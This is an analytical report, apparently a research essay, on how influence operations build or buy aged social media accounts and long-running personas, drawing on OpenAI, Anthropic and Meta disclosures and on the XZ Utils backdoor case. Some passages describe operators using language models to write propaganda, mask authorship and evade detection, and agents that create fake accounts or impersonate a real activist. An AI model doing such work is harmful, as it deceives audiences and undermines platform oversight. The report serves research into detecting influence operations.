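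To find more cases, the researchers compared old and new profiles in an archive of 1 percent of all tweets from September 2011 to June 2020. They labelled several thousand name changes by hand, many of them by state-linked accounts that Twitter had exposed, and trained software to look for similar ones. It flagged about 106,000 accounts. These are only suspected cases, because in a test on popular accounts, even the version of the software with the fewest false alarms flagged more than a third of the changes that people had judged not to be misleading.

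In the more reliable hand-labelled cases, about 32 percent of the repurposed accounts had lost tweets around the time of the name change, compared with 5 percent of accounts that had changed their names for other reasons. A new owner who deletes the tweets keeps the registration date and the followers, which is enough to pass an age rule, but a curious reader would find an old account with almost nothing in it.

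YouTube channels are easier to track because each has an identifier that stays the same when its name changes. Cuevas and colleagues tracked 4,641 channels advertised for sale between October 2024 and March 2025. Of these, 1,024 took on a new identity, typically about a month after being listed. On average they gained subscribers afterwards, so most of the existing audience either didn't notice or didn't mind.

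About 53 percent of the renamed channels later posted about subjects the researchers classed as sensitive under YouTube's policies, such as politics, news and cryptocurrency. Others became a musician's page or a travel vlog. The researchers judged this from titles and descriptions and didn't check whether any of the material was false.

About 85 percent of the advertised YouTube channels survived for 200 days, so YouTube removed roughly 2.4 percent a month. Changing identity made no significant difference to a channel's survival. The removal rate is about half the 5 percent a month assumed for home-grown personas, so a purchased channel may be a safer place to keep a persona than a new account.

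Buyers of these channels don't seem to have been paying mainly for age. The oldest video on a renamed channel was 20 months old on average, compared with 11 years in a sample of ordinary channels. Cuevas and colleagues conclude that buyers prefer channels that look established, whether or not they are old. This measure probably exaggerates the difference, because an old channel looks young if its owner has deleted the early videos.

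Marketplaces account for only part of the renaming. In a random sample of 1.4 million channels, drawn from an index of 68 million, about 0.25 percent changed identity between January and March 2025. At that rate, roughly 1 percent would do so in a year.

### The International Burke Institute

An operator can also borrow a past without using anyone's account. The International Burke Institute presents itself as an "expert community" based in Israel. Its website went live under a domain registered in February 2025. For the Fortune report *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) checked the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and found nothing published on the site before October 2025. Yet the site claimed to have eminent experts such as Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky, and offered a large body of research.

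On 25 August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) identified the institute as the apparent core of an influence operation. The company had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts, very likely from Russia, whose users had been promoting the institute. It examined 36 articles that the site had attributed to its experts and dated between September 2025 and May 2026. Of these, 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet, and some of the originals were years old.

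The site had also credited some of the articles to the wrong people. It attributed a Cambridge University Press article on the China–Pakistan Economic Corridor to a professor at another university. A study of migration governance appeared under the name and photograph of Kate Howell, an Australian food scientist. This may have been a careless mix-up, because one of the study's real authors is Kate Hooper, and the site changed the name to hers after OpenAI published its findings. The copy was dated January 2026, nine months after the original, so in that case at least, the site was borrowing the authors' expertise and not trying to make itself look older.

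The list of experts was also unreliable. Quiroz-Gutierrez found that it included people who had died before the institute existed, and one living author learned she was on it only when Fortune contacted her. Brandt reports in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that at least three current or former experts at her own organisation, the Council on Foreign Relations, were listed although they had never heard of the institute.

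The institute rejects the claim that it isn't a legitimate think tank. In a statement responding to coverage in the French newspaper Le Monde, it argued that other people's use of its name, publications or index "does not, in itself, constitute evidence of cooperation". That is true, and OpenAI doesn't claim to know the connections between the institute, the operators in Russia and a handful of real people in Israel who may have represented the institute. But the denial doesn't explain the copied articles, which anyone can compare with the originals. Brandt adds that the statement was unsigned and didn't address UNICEF's denial that the two were partners. The evidence for the Russian link is harder for outsiders to check because much of it comes from OpenAI's own records.

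The operators made little use of ChatGPT to give the institute a past. They used it mainly to write posts promoting the site's articles on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram, and to write replies to real Substack users, typically asking them to follow the institute. They told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic clues that they were Russian. One operator also generated German posts for a Telegram channel that criticised Ukraine and the German government, and another made logos for a dozen channels.

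The operators copied the site's research and possibly translated it. OpenAI says its models didn't write the site's articles or its reports on countries' "sovereignty", which were based on an index that favoured Russia, though another company's model could have. The operators were careful to hide their language in the posts advertising the site, but left a clue to it in an article there that referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition". "Svetofor" is a Slavic word for "traffic light" that a German or English writer would be unlikely to choose.

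Copying was even cheaper than using a language model and gave the operators work by real experts, but investigators could find the originals. Invented articles would have avoided that problem, and Meta found that the operators had also tried to place papers by fictitious authors on academic sites. The promotional posts were also a weak point, because OpenAI's investigation started with them and led to the institute.

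The operation's reach was modest. Most posts got few views, though the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI put it at the lower end of Category Three on the six-level Breakout Scale, which measures how far an influence operation spreads. Category Three means it appeared on several platforms and showed some signs of reaching real audiences.

A borrowed record like this wouldn't pass a platform's longevity check, because it didn't make the institute's own accounts any older. It works only on human readers, and only until somebody contacts the people named.

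### Has AI made old accounts cheaper?

Language models ought to lower the price of accounts with a long record of posts, because sellers can now generate the posts cheaply. They should affect the price of idle accounts much less, because nobody had to write posts for those. If sellers compete, they should pass some of the savings on to buyers.

Some sellers appear to use AI to grow accounts. Cuevas and colleagues describe a channel of entertaining facts, made mostly with AI tools, that had 1.19 million subscribers when its owner put it up for sale. It later became a political news channel with no trace of its former identity. About 11 percent of the renamed channels from the marketplace contained AI-generated material, compared with 2 percent of ordinary ones. But those figures depend on creators disclosing their use of AI, and some of the material may date from after the sale.

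The number of accounts for sale has also grown. One marketplace had 25,404 listings across all platforms, about eight times as many as an earlier study found there between 2019 and 2021. Part of that increase may be old listings that nobody took down. Any real increase in supply could come from cheaper production or from growing demand.

None of these studies shows that prices have fallen. The few figures available suggest a rise, from a median of 4 cents for a Twitter account in 2012–13 to $9 for a new X account in 2026. This is weak evidence, because the first price was for bulk orders and the second was for a single account from one shop. Platforms have also changed their checks, and when they remove more fakes, a seller's costs rise even if the writing is free.

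A better test would compare the prices of idle accounts with those of accounts of the same age, on the same platform, that have years of ordinary posts. If language models have made a posting history cheap to produce, the price gap should be shrinking. None of the price surveys described here measures that gap.

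## How old the accounts in detected AI-run networks were

If the lower cost of writing with AI has made operators more patient, some exposed networks should contain accounts that operators kept for years before using. Few published cases include such accounts. Where investigators give creation dates, most accounts were weeks or months old when operators began using them, but investigators rarely give these dates. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used its models, and gives creation dates for a whole set of fake accounts in only one.

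An account's age depends on when it is measured. Suppose an operator opens an account in June and first uses it in July, a company detects it in September, and the case is published a year after that. The account is one month old at first use, three months old at detection and fifteen months old at publication. Age at first use best indicates whether the operator waited, but investigators more often know the two later dates. Ages calculated from those dates can make an operator look more patient than it was.

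### The operators last longer than their accounts

In March 2025, Anthropic described a commercial "influence-as-a-service" operation that ran about 100 personas on Facebook and X. The operation used Claude to write for the personas and to decide when each should comment on, like or share other people's posts. It aimed for persistence rather than virality. The accounts interacted steadily with real users, and none of their posts went viral.

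Of the networks described here, this one comes closest to using a language model to maintain long-lived personas. Anthropic published no creation dates, so outsiders can't tell whether the personas were three months or three years old. The operator had stayed in business after losing access to one company's model, since OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) linked the operation to an actor that OpenAI had already disrupted in 2024, in a case it called "A2Z".

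Other operators have come back in much the same way. Anthropic found a Kenyan campaign after OpenAI passed on a tip about somebody who had returned to its platform after a ban. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) says that Doppelganger, a Russian campaign it first reported in 2022, suddenly stopped on its platforms earlier this year and returned a month later with the same "brute-force" tactics. An influence operation can evidently last for years while its accounts change, so its age is a poor guide to the age of its personas.

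### Networks opened for the job

The one Anthropic case with good dates is a network of about 70 fake news websites, each paired with an X account. More than 250 other X accounts posed as readers and commented on the articles. Anthropic traced the network to a digital advertising agency in France, which seems to have changed its political position to suit its clients. Claude wrote some of the articles from scratch and adapted others from real journalism, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite directions for different audiences. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, or roughly 127 per site.

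The operators registered the websites within a ten-week period in mid-2025 and created most of the fake accounts in June and July. On 11 September, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of one another, which Anthropic noticed. Accounts from June and July were then 6 to 15 weeks old, too young to meet a six-month minimum age.

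The accounts may not have stayed too young to meet a six-month age requirement. Anthropic's report covers activity that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, so the accounts were at least four months old when it banned the operator. The ban ended the supply of articles from Claude but couldn't remove anything from X. Any accounts that X left alone would have reached six months by the end of January 2026, without any planning by the operator.

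A second commercial operation did put each of its fake X accounts, about 1,000 in all, through a warm-up period before using it. Its owners, whom Anthropic linked to a technology company in Istanbul, sold access to a platform for manipulating elections, mainly in Malaysia. The platform managed the accounts, profiled voters in all 222 Malaysian constituencies and ran a fake news site. Claude helped build the software and rewrote news for the site.

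Anthropic doesn't say how long the warm-up lasted. The news site's domain dates from 10 May 2026, and Anthropic had stopped the activity by the end of August, so the site was less than four months old. The X accounts may have been older. Anyone running a platform built for repeated sale would have good reason to keep a stock of ready accounts, as Team Jorge did, but the warm-up could also have been two weeks of harmless posts.

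The clearest case of accounts made for immediate use comes from China. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked for help editing reports on "cyber special operations", a programme of covert influence and harassment. According to one report, the user's province alone had 300 operators, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere. Together, the teams used thousands of accounts on more than 300 foreign platforms. OpenAI couldn't verify all of this, but it found online activity that matched several of the user's claims.

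In mid-October 2025, a user asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia. ChatGPT refused. By the end of the month, the user had returned with a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The accounts OpenAI found had creation dates clustered around late October. According to the user, platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within the first few days.

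This case helps test whether cost keeps operators from waiting before they use their accounts. A programme that can pay hundreds of people could have paid to keep old personas in reserve long before language models made writing cheaper. The user's reports also mention locally run models such as DeepSeek and Qwen, so the programme probably had cheap text too. The operators still used new accounts and lost many of them almost immediately. They may have cared more about responding within two weeks, or their superiors may have counted posts rather than surviving accounts.

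A similar but smaller campaign, which OpenAI calls "Trolling Stone", defended an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina, and attacked the local edition of *Rolling Stone* for an article about him. Users in several countries had ChatGPT write news articles and comments in Argentinian Spanish. The operation published articles on Facebook Pages that posed as Argentinian news outlets. The Pages were all registered on 14 and 15 October 2025, and critical comments were appearing under the magazine's posts by early November.

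The operators had four months to prepare after the magazine's article appeared in June, but their Pages were only days or weeks old. The written instructions required each fake account to post 20 times a day, four times the rate assumed earlier for an ordinary-looking persona. OpenAI gives no creation dates for the accounts that left the comments, so some may have been older.

### Accounts that agents opened or took over

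In September 2026, The New York Times reported on campaigns in which AI agents, programs that operate software and complete tasks on their own, did almost all the work. According to the version in The Indian Express, operators in Iran, China and Israel downloaded open-weight Chinese models and used them to run hundreds of agents. The agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, then quickly filled them with posts about politics and current events. US officials and researchers attributed the Chinese and Iranian campaigns to states and traced two Israeli campaigns to private companies.

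The Iranian personas posed as ordinary Americans, shared popular memes, criticised the Republican Party and tagged journalists and politicians. They were active in the first half of 2026 and had nearly 80,000 followers. This appears to be the network covered in Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026). Meta announced it on 27 August, and it had only four Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts. Combat Antisemitism Movement's *Meta Removes Iran-Linked Network That Faked American Personas* (2026) gives a similar follower count, about 79,400, and says the personas claimed to be activists, students and graphic designers in Washington, San Diego and Atlanta.

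None of these reports gives creation dates for the personas. If the agents opened the accounts for this campaign, they were probably less than a year old when Meta removed them, which would make their following fairly impressive. About 79,400 people or accounts followed at least one of the 31 Instagram personas, an average of at least 2,560 followers per persona. Less is known about the Chinese campaign. News' *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (2026) describes the campaigns in general as relatively crude.

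IntelEye, one of the Israeli companies, bought its accounts. The Tel Aviv firm told the Times it had acquired 10,000 social media accounts and handed them to agents running on DeepSeek. Only about 1,000 were operational, according to The Jerusalem Post. The agents commented on other people's posts in the run-up to Israel's elections, some supporting Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and others opposing him. A co-founder said the agents weren't very successful and that the company had been conducting defensive research, not an influence campaign. The co-founder also said the company should have told the platforms about the experiment, according to ynet, an Israeli news site. Meta called the activity an apparent attempt to create inauthentic accounts across several platforms and said its automated systems had removed most of them.

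If the other 9,000 accounts didn't work when IntelEye bought them, the company paid for ten accounts for every one it could use. At that failure rate, even $20 accounts would have been no cheaper than growing its own. But IntelEye may have paid much less, and ynet's wording could also mean that it never activated the rest. Nobody has said how old the accounts were. The Indian Express dates the operation to the summer of 2026, while ynet says American intelligence had noticed the company's activity by the start of that year.

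### Accounts that waited

The main exception to the pattern of young accounts is PRISONBREAK, a network named and described in a 2025 report by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. The network used more than 50 X accounts to urge Iranians to rise up against their government, often with AI-generated images and videos. It was created in 2023, but almost all of its activity came after January 2025, and some coincided with Israel's military campaign against Iran that June. Citizen Lab thought the most likely operator was an Israeli government agency or a closely supervised contractor, though it couldn't establish this for certain.

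These accounts would have passed any of the formal age rules described earlier. They are weaker evidence that AI helps operators keep personas for years, because idle accounts need no writing and AI supplied material once the campaign was under way. It is also unclear whether the wait was deliberate, since an operator may have registered the accounts for a 2025 campaign or for an earlier one that never happened.

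The Chinese campaign also had an old account among its new ones. One X account insulted a Chinese dissident and a human rights group nine times between 13 and 17 January 2025, then posted nothing for ten months until it began attacking Takaichi on 19 November. The account was older by then but no more credible, since anyone who scrolled down could see the January posts. OpenAI used the account to connect the new campaign to the harassment in January.

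Chinese operators may have prepared other accounts well in advance. The ChatGPT user claimed that operators had created fake Bluesky accounts in the names of leading dissidents, in case the real people ever joined. OpenAI found five accounts that seemed to impersonate a single dissident, all created on 5 December 2024. An operator who wants to occupy a name has good reason to register early and leave the account idle, but five impostor accounts with the same registration date are easy to find together.

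Another Iranian operation seems to have worked more gradually. It began on X in 2024 and later spread to Meta's platforms, where Meta removed it before it had gained a large following. According to The Record, Meta's David Agranovich told reporters that such operations "often try to build credibility first" by forming relationships with people before introducing political messages. He was describing warm-up, but his description doesn't show how long any one account spent on it.

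Some operators avoided starting from nothing in other ways. In OpenAI's "No Bell" case, a likely Russian user generated articles about African politics that appeared on Facebook Pages posing as local news outlets. One Page, "Kenya Watchtower", had previously been called "Farmtown5", which suggests that the operation acquired an unrelated Page and renamed it. Anthropic also found an operation linked to an exiled Iranian opposition movement that used an AI agent to impersonate a real activist on Telegram. The agent read about 8,400 of his posts to copy his style, then held live political conversations with his contacts. A fake persona posting five times a day would need more than four and a half years to write as many posts. The account's age would hardly have mattered to contacts who thought they already knew the person.

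### What reached an audience

The published cases suggest that an account's reach depends more on followers and established outlets than on age, although age often goes together with both. Waiting for accounts to age would be worthwhile if older accounts reached more people.

The best comparison comes from "Fish Food", a content operation linked to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X. One of its users had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. The most popular tweet received more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular received 57 on an account with 827. OpenAI concludes that follower counts probably explain the difference better than the use of AI does.

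That is a reasonable conclusion, since the tweets came from the same batch. Follower counts may not explain the whole difference in views, because the larger account had about 730 times as many followers but 2,600 times as many views. It is also unclear who controlled these accounts. They had no declared connection to Rybar and seem to have posted other material, so the account with 600,000 followers may have belonged to a real commentator who received or copied the text. OpenAI doesn't report when any of the accounts were created.

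Anthropic also says that most of the content it found drew little or no genuine engagement, and that the widest reach came through state media. It gave its highest Breakout Scale rating, Category Four, to a Russian operation in the Central African Republic that broadcast daily through a radio station created in 2017 by Wagner, the Russian mercenary group. The operation used Claude to write scripts and posts, but its audience came from years of broadcasting. Anthropic put the French news-site network and the Malaysian platform in Category Two, which means they had spread across platforms without reaching real communities.

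New accounts can also get attention when real news websites publish their articles. OpenAI placed "Trolling Stone" and "No Bell" at the low end of Category Four because this had happened with some of their articles. The Facebook Pages behind "Trolling Stone" had only a few hundred followers each, and typical posts drew single-digit engagement. The articles in "No Bell" often carried the name of a fake academic, and editors who published them apparently relied on his supposed credentials, which didn't require checking the age of a Facebook Page.

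The recently created Iranian personas attracted tens of thousands of followers in about six months, probably helped by popular memes. But followers can be fake, as some of the French network's early followers were, and real followers may pay little attention. The other Iranian operation had 41,000 Instagram followers but received minimal engagement from real users.

Operators' own figures are even less reliable. The Malaysian platform's dashboards showed millions of views, but the operators had built the dashboards and could set a target for artificial views. Anthropic saw a request for one million artificial views on an account belonging to Malaysia's prime minister. Operators can deliver such numbers to a client without persuading anyone. The Chinese user reported more modest results. One unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of those posts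 (under 0.3 percent) got over 300 shares or comments.

None of these investigations measured whether the accounts changed anyone's opinion, and neither does the Breakout Scale. Because the scale measures only spread, it may badly underrate the personas that benefit most from a long history. A fake friend who wins one official's trust over two years would have almost no measurable reach. In the Telegram case, the impersonators sent a fabricated headline to more than 30 contacts at once. Reaching 30 people who trust the sender could matter more than reaching thousands who don't know the sender and scroll past, but Anthropic had no way to find out whether the recipients believed the headline.

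Some operations may also do harm without persuading an audience. The Chinese user claimed that operators had provoked a dissident into arguing on X and then filed thousands of reports against his replies. OpenAI confirmed that X had restricted his account but did not confirm that the reports were the cause. If they were, the operators got what they wanted even though hardly anyone had seen their posts. Whether new accounts can achieve this depends on how much weight a platform gives their reports.

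### The cases side by side

The table uses "unknown" where no published figure is available. Public exposure often came months after a company had noticed or removed a network.

| Network | What AI did | Accounts created | In use | Made public | People | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial network of about 100 personas | Wrote posts and chose when to comment, like or share | Unknown | By early 2025 | March 2025 | Unknown | Steady contact with real users, nothing viral |
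| French news-site network | Wrote and rewrote articles | Mostly June–July 2025 | By September 2025 | September 2026 | One Claude account at an agency | Category Two |
| Malaysian platform | Built software, rewrote news | Unknown; news site registered May 2026 | By August 2026 | September 2026 | Unknown | Category Two |
| Campaign against Takaichi | Local models, by the operators' account | Clustered around late October 2025 | October–November 2025 | February 2026 | Part of a programme with hundreds of staff | Almost no engagement |
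| "Trolling Stone" | Wrote articles and comments | Pages on 14–15 October 2025 | October–November 2025 | February 2026 | Users in several countries | Small Pages, but some articles on news sites |
| "Fish Food" | Wrote batches of comments | Unknown | By August 2025 | February 2026 | Unknown | From 57 to over 150,000 views in one batch |
| Iranian "Americans" | Agents opened and ran accounts | Unknown | First half of 2026 | August 2026 | Very few, reportedly | About 79,400 followers |
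| IntelEye | Agents ran purchased accounts | Unknown | 2026 | September 2026 | Unknown | Not very successful, according to the company |
| PRISONBREAK | Made images and videos | 2023 | Mostly from January 2025 | October 2025 | Unknown | Limited; some posts had tens of thousands of views |

Anthropic's report also describes an influence operation that the company linked to officials in the United Arab Emirates, in which one Claude user managed about 300 fake influencer accounts. But Anthropic doesn't say when the operators created the accounts or how many other people helped run them, so the figure can't show how far AI has cut the need for staff.

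### Are old accounts rare, or just hard to catch?

Several of these operators clearly didn't wait for their accounts to age. The campaign against Takaichi responded to something she had said, so its operators could have had two-year-old personas ready for it only by keeping a general reserve. The agency in France sold its services to changing clients, and IntelEye bought accounts. Even with cheaper upkeep, operators like these still need to know in advance what a persona will be for.

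The investigators whose reports make up this evidence are more likely to find impatient operators, so the evidence doesn't show that few operators wait. Anthropic sees operations while their operators are planning them and writing the material, and often stops them before they find an audience, so it catches many accounts young, including any that their owners meant to keep. In a separate surveillance case, a company had used Claude to create more than 255 synthetic social media identities. Anthropic thought the company was probably building a stock to deploy later, and found no sign that it had used them. Even if the company had planned to wait three years, the identities would look young in any list of detected accounts.

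Social media platforms usually notice an operation after it starts to post, and an account that is only ageing gives them little to detect. Meta writes in its discussion of scams that "dormant accounts produce no content to classify," so it relies on signs of coordination and tips from partners to find them. A persona in a long warm-up does post, but its posts about gardening or football look just like everyone else's.

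Another, simpler reason to expect mostly young networks in 2026 is that patient operators who started with recent language models have barely had time to finish waiting. To illustrate how large this effect could be, suppose that every month from January 2024, ten operators start networks that they will use after one month, and another ten start networks that they will use after 24 months. No operator loses a network while waiting. Once a network is in use, it has a 10 percent chance of exposure each month, regardless of its age.

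By the start of September 2026, each group has started 320 networks, and investigators have exposed about 223 of the quick ones and 29 of the patient ones. Operators who waited only a month therefore account for 89 percent of the exposed networks, even though half of all operators are patient and their networks are no harder to catch once active. If patient networks were also half as likely to be exposed each month, they would make up only about 7 percent of the exposed networks.

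Old accounts do get caught, however, including those in PRISONBREAK and most of the suspended Twitter accounts in the older study mentioned earlier. Networks can also grow old after their discovery. The pro-Russian Telegram accounts that Graphika uncovered in late 2024 were still active a year later. Age by itself therefore probably doesn't hide a network from investigators. It seems more likely that they miss small, well-separated groups of personas of any age, and that patient operators are more likely to run such groups.

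On this evidence, many operators who use AI are content with new or purchased accounts. The number who are aging their own accounts is unknown. None of the exposed networks described here contains a persona that a language model is known to have kept active and consistent for two years, and PRISONBREAK's accounts were mostly idle while they aged.

In the invented example, patient networks make up about a fifth of those newly exposed in the year to September 2026 and just under half two years later, because by then patient operators reach the end of their wait as often as quick ones do. Investigators could check for a similar rise among real networks by publishing creation dates and first-use dates for every network they expose. A rise by 2028 would suggest that many operators had been waiting. If there were no rise, either few had waited or those who had were much harder to catch, and the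 dates alone couldn't show which.

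## Personas that were kept for years

The best-documented long-running persona of recent years is Jia Tan, a name used by somebody who helped to maintain XZ Utils from October 2021 to March 2024. XZ Utils is a free set of programs for compressing files that many versions of the Linux operating system include. Jia Tan earned enough trust to take over much of the project, then hid a backdoor in it, a secret way into computers that run the software. Most of this happened before language models could do such work unaided, so the case is a useful baseline for what a long-running persona could achieve when people did the work themselves.

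### Twenty-nine months as Jia Tan

XZ Utils is open source, so anyone can read its code and propose changes (patches), but only a maintainer can add them to the official version. For years the main maintainer was a volunteer, Lasse Collin, who had designed the file format with help from others. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs the attack from public emails and code records.

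| Date | Months since first patch | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2021 | 0 | Jia Tan sends a first, harmless patch |
| 7 February 2022 | 3 | Collin accepts a patch into the official code |
| 29 June 2022 | 8 | Collin calls Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer already" |
| 30 December 2022 | 14 | Jia Tan adds code without going through Collin |
| 18 March 2023 | 17 | Jia Tan publishes a release for the first time |
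| 19 January 2024 | 27 | Jia Tan gains control of the project's web page |
| 23–24 February 2024 | 28 | Jia Tan adds the backdoor and publishes it |
| 29 March 2024 | 29 | Andres Freund reveals the backdoor |

Jia Tan had help from other personas. In April 2022, a "Jigar Kumar" began complaining on the project's mailing list that Jia Tan's patches were taking too long, although Collin had already accepted four of them. In May, a "Dennis Ens" asked whether anyone still maintained a related version of the software. When Kumar wrote that nothing would improve without a new maintainer, Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that the project was an unpaid hobby. Ens said he was sorry to hear it and suggested that Collin hand over one of the two versions.

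The journalist Brian Krebs later noticed that many of the email addresses involved had never appeared anywhere else on the internet, even in leaked data. A third helper, "Hans Jansen", contributed a change in June 2023 that later gave the backdoor something to attach to. Jansen reappeared in March 2024 to urge Debian, a widely used version of Linux, to adopt the infected release. The helpers were probably all fake. None of them needed a long record, because their job was to pressure people who already trusted Jia Tan or might come to.

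A co-maintainer could add code without anyone's approval, as The Intercept (2024) explained. The position also meant that bug reports went to both Jia Tan and Collin, as did warnings from a Google service that automatically tests open-source software. In July 2023, Jia Tan switched off part of that testing. Jia Tan also prepared the packages that Linux distributors download. The script that installed the backdoor was only in those packages, not in the public code, and the backdoor itself was in test files of a kind that nobody reviews closely. Few other people were there to notice, since everyone except Collin and Jia Tan accounted for only 110 of the project's 2,657 recorded changes.

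The backdoor would have let the attacker run commands on certain Linux systems without logging in. It had reached test versions of the Linux systems Debian and Fedora when Freund found it. On 20 March, nine days before Freund's announcement, Collin proposed listing Jia Tan as a maintainer of the compression code in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

Nobody outside the operation knows how much work this took, so this is a rough estimate based on assumed hours. If one programmer spent a day a week on Jia Tan for the first 14 months and half of each week for the remaining 15, the total would be about 1,800 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work. At $60 an hour, that is about $107,000. Working one day a week throughout would have cost about $60,000, and working full-time about $300,000. Any specialists who designed the backdoor would have cost extra. The middle estimate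 is about 50 times the $2,090 calculated earlier for a two-year persona with a human writer, because Jia Tan had to produce code that worked.

The persona was consistent, with a few slips. One change had a different email address, and another had a longer name, "Jia Cheong Tan". Some changes seemed to come from a different time zone, which might have revealed where the operator was. Colomar (2024) called these a "red herring" and concluded that all of Jia Tan's own actions had the same time zone, eight hours ahead of universal time. Anyone can set a computer's clock to another zone, so the consistent time zone is better evidence of the operator's discipline than of their location.

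The backdoor was discovered because of a performance problem, not because of the persona's behaviour. According to TechTarget, Freund, a Microsoft developer who works on the database PostgreSQL, noticed that remote logins on a Debian system were slow and used a surprising amount of processing power. He traced the problem to the XZ library. If the backdoor had run a little faster, it might have reached many more computers.

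After more than two years of preparation, the plan could also have failed for an unrelated reason. On 29 February 2024, a developer proposed that another Linux component stop loading the XZ library, which would apparently have defeated the attack. The project accepted the change on 5 March. One security researcher has speculated that the attacker knew about the change and hurried.

Writing was therefore a small part of the work behind Jia Tan. The operator had to choose a suitable project years ahead, keep the plan secret and program competently until the plan could be carried out. The foresight to choose the right project was probably the rarest of the abilities required, since a skilled programmer who picked the wrong one could have worked for the same two years and ended up with nothing.

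### When people wrote every word

Other human-run personas depended much more on writing. The Internet Research Agency ran "Jenna Abrams" on Twitter from 2014 to 2017. The persona was an outspoken American who joked about celebrities and everyday annoyances, and later posted more often about immigration and race. The account gained about 70,000 followers, and large news organisations quoted it. The Daily Beast exposed it in November 2017. An agency with hundreds of staff could easily keep an account open for three years, but it needed a writer who could be funny in colloquial American English. A language model would help most with a persona like this, which didn't have to be ready for any particular event.

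The persona "Marcella Flores" needed far less text. In 2021 the security company Proofpoint described how hackers linked to Iran had posed as an aerobics instructor in Liverpool to befriend an employee of an aerospace defence contractor's subsidiary. The Facebook profile had photographs from as early as 2018. The hackers corresponded with the employee for months, and sent photographs and a video, before emailing malware disguised as a diet survey in June 2021. One person could easily have written all the messages. Choosing the right target and keeping the relationship believable took more care. Because the hackers used a single persona with one target, investigators had little to link to anything else.

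Team Jorge had a harder time staying secret, and reporters exposed its avatars in February 2023. According to The Guardian, some of the avatars had credit cards and accounts with Amazon and Airbnb, which made them look like people with lives outside politics. But the group had to demonstrate its software to attract clients, which gave the undercover reporters a chance to see it, and cheaper writing wouldn't have removed that risk.

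Operators were also building publication records for invented authors before ChatGPT existed. Polskie Radio's *Russia exploited identities of deceased Africans to spread pro-Kremlin propaganda* (2025) summarises an Al Jazeera investigation that identified at least 15 fictitious writers. Together they had published more than 200 articles since early 2021, many attacking French influence in Africa and praising Russia's military role there. One, Gregoire Cyrille Dongobada, was supposedly a political and military analyst from the Central African Republic living in Paris. At least 75 articles were published under his name, according to Al Jazeera's *The ‘ghost reporters’ writing pro-Russian propaganda in West Africa*.

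A journalist paid a newspaper in Burkina Faso about $80 to publish one of Dongobada's articles. If that was a typical price, and a human writer spent five hours on each article at $5 an hour, each published article cost $105. A language model could write a 1,000-word article for little more than a cent, but the total would fall only to about $80 because the newspaper would still charge for publication. Some editors may have published the articles for free, in which case writing was a much larger share of the cost.

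These authors' records could also serve more than one purpose. Graphika's *Umbrae Ex Machina* traced fake reporters and experts through 658 web addresses, including articles and social media posts. Some of these personas had already appeared in another Russia-aligned operation, which used them to plant stories about Ukrainian and Western corruption.

### Fake authors who used ChatGPT

"Dr Manuel Godsin", the fake academic behind many of the "No Bell" articles described earlier, had a more carefully documented past than most fake personas. His biographies gave him a doctorate from the University of Bergen and a job at an "International Centre for Political and Strategic Studies". OpenAI found no trace of him in the university's library or in Norway's national research database. His photograph appeared on a Russian networking site, on the profile of a law student from St Petersburg, where it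 had apparently been posted in the 2010s.

OpenAI found his name on 53 articles. ADF Magazine reports that Code for Africa, which investigated him afterwards, counted 38 pieces published 73 times on at least 27 websites in eight African countries. The totals may differ because the same article often appeared on several sites. According to Vanguard's *AI ‘expert’ exposed* (2026), one of South Africa's largest media groups published some of the articles as serious analysis, and other outlets, including Microsoft's news portal MSN, republished them.

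A person still directed the work. The ChatGPT user sometimes pasted in Russian instructions, attributed to a manager, with detailed comments on drafts. The user also asked for text without long dashes, to hide that a model had written it. One Ghanaian site published an article with garbled sentences because somebody had deleted the dashes. Neither investigation dates the first Godsin article, so the 53 articles show that the persona was productive but not that it had existed for long.

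The dates are better documented for "Bogus Bylines", an Iranian operation that OpenAI exposed on 8 October 2026. It used seven invented authors, most of them supposedly American freelancers, and placed almost 100 articles in publications around the world. Mina (2026), in *Iran's Borrowed Faces*, dates the earliest known article to July 2025 and says that publication sped up in March 2026, after war broke out between Iran, Israel and the United States. The operation was about 15 months old when OpenAI exposed it, though some of the personas may have been created later.

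Accounts disagree about other details. VOA's *Open AI says Iranian regime used ChatGPT to create fake articles* says the articles appeared in 12 outlets and dates the last article to September. Infobae's *Una campaña iraní publicó artículos falsos en medios estadounidenses reales utilizando ChatGPT* (2026), a Spanish version of a Washington Post story, reports at least 20 outlets. 24 Kanal's *OpenAI выявила масштабные операции России и Ирана с использованием ChatGPT* (2026) dates the newest article to October. VOA also blames agents of the Iranian government, but OpenAI said only that the activity looked like the work of a commercial firm it couldn't identify.

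Almost 100 articles in 15 months is fewer than seven a month, or about one per author, which one freelancer could have written. The operators seem to have needed help less with volume than with making the articles sound right to editors. They gave ChatGPT a draft in English, had it revise the text to fit an outlet's guidelines, and then asked for a pitch email. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that an Iranian operation would have struggled much more with this a few years ago, according to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*.

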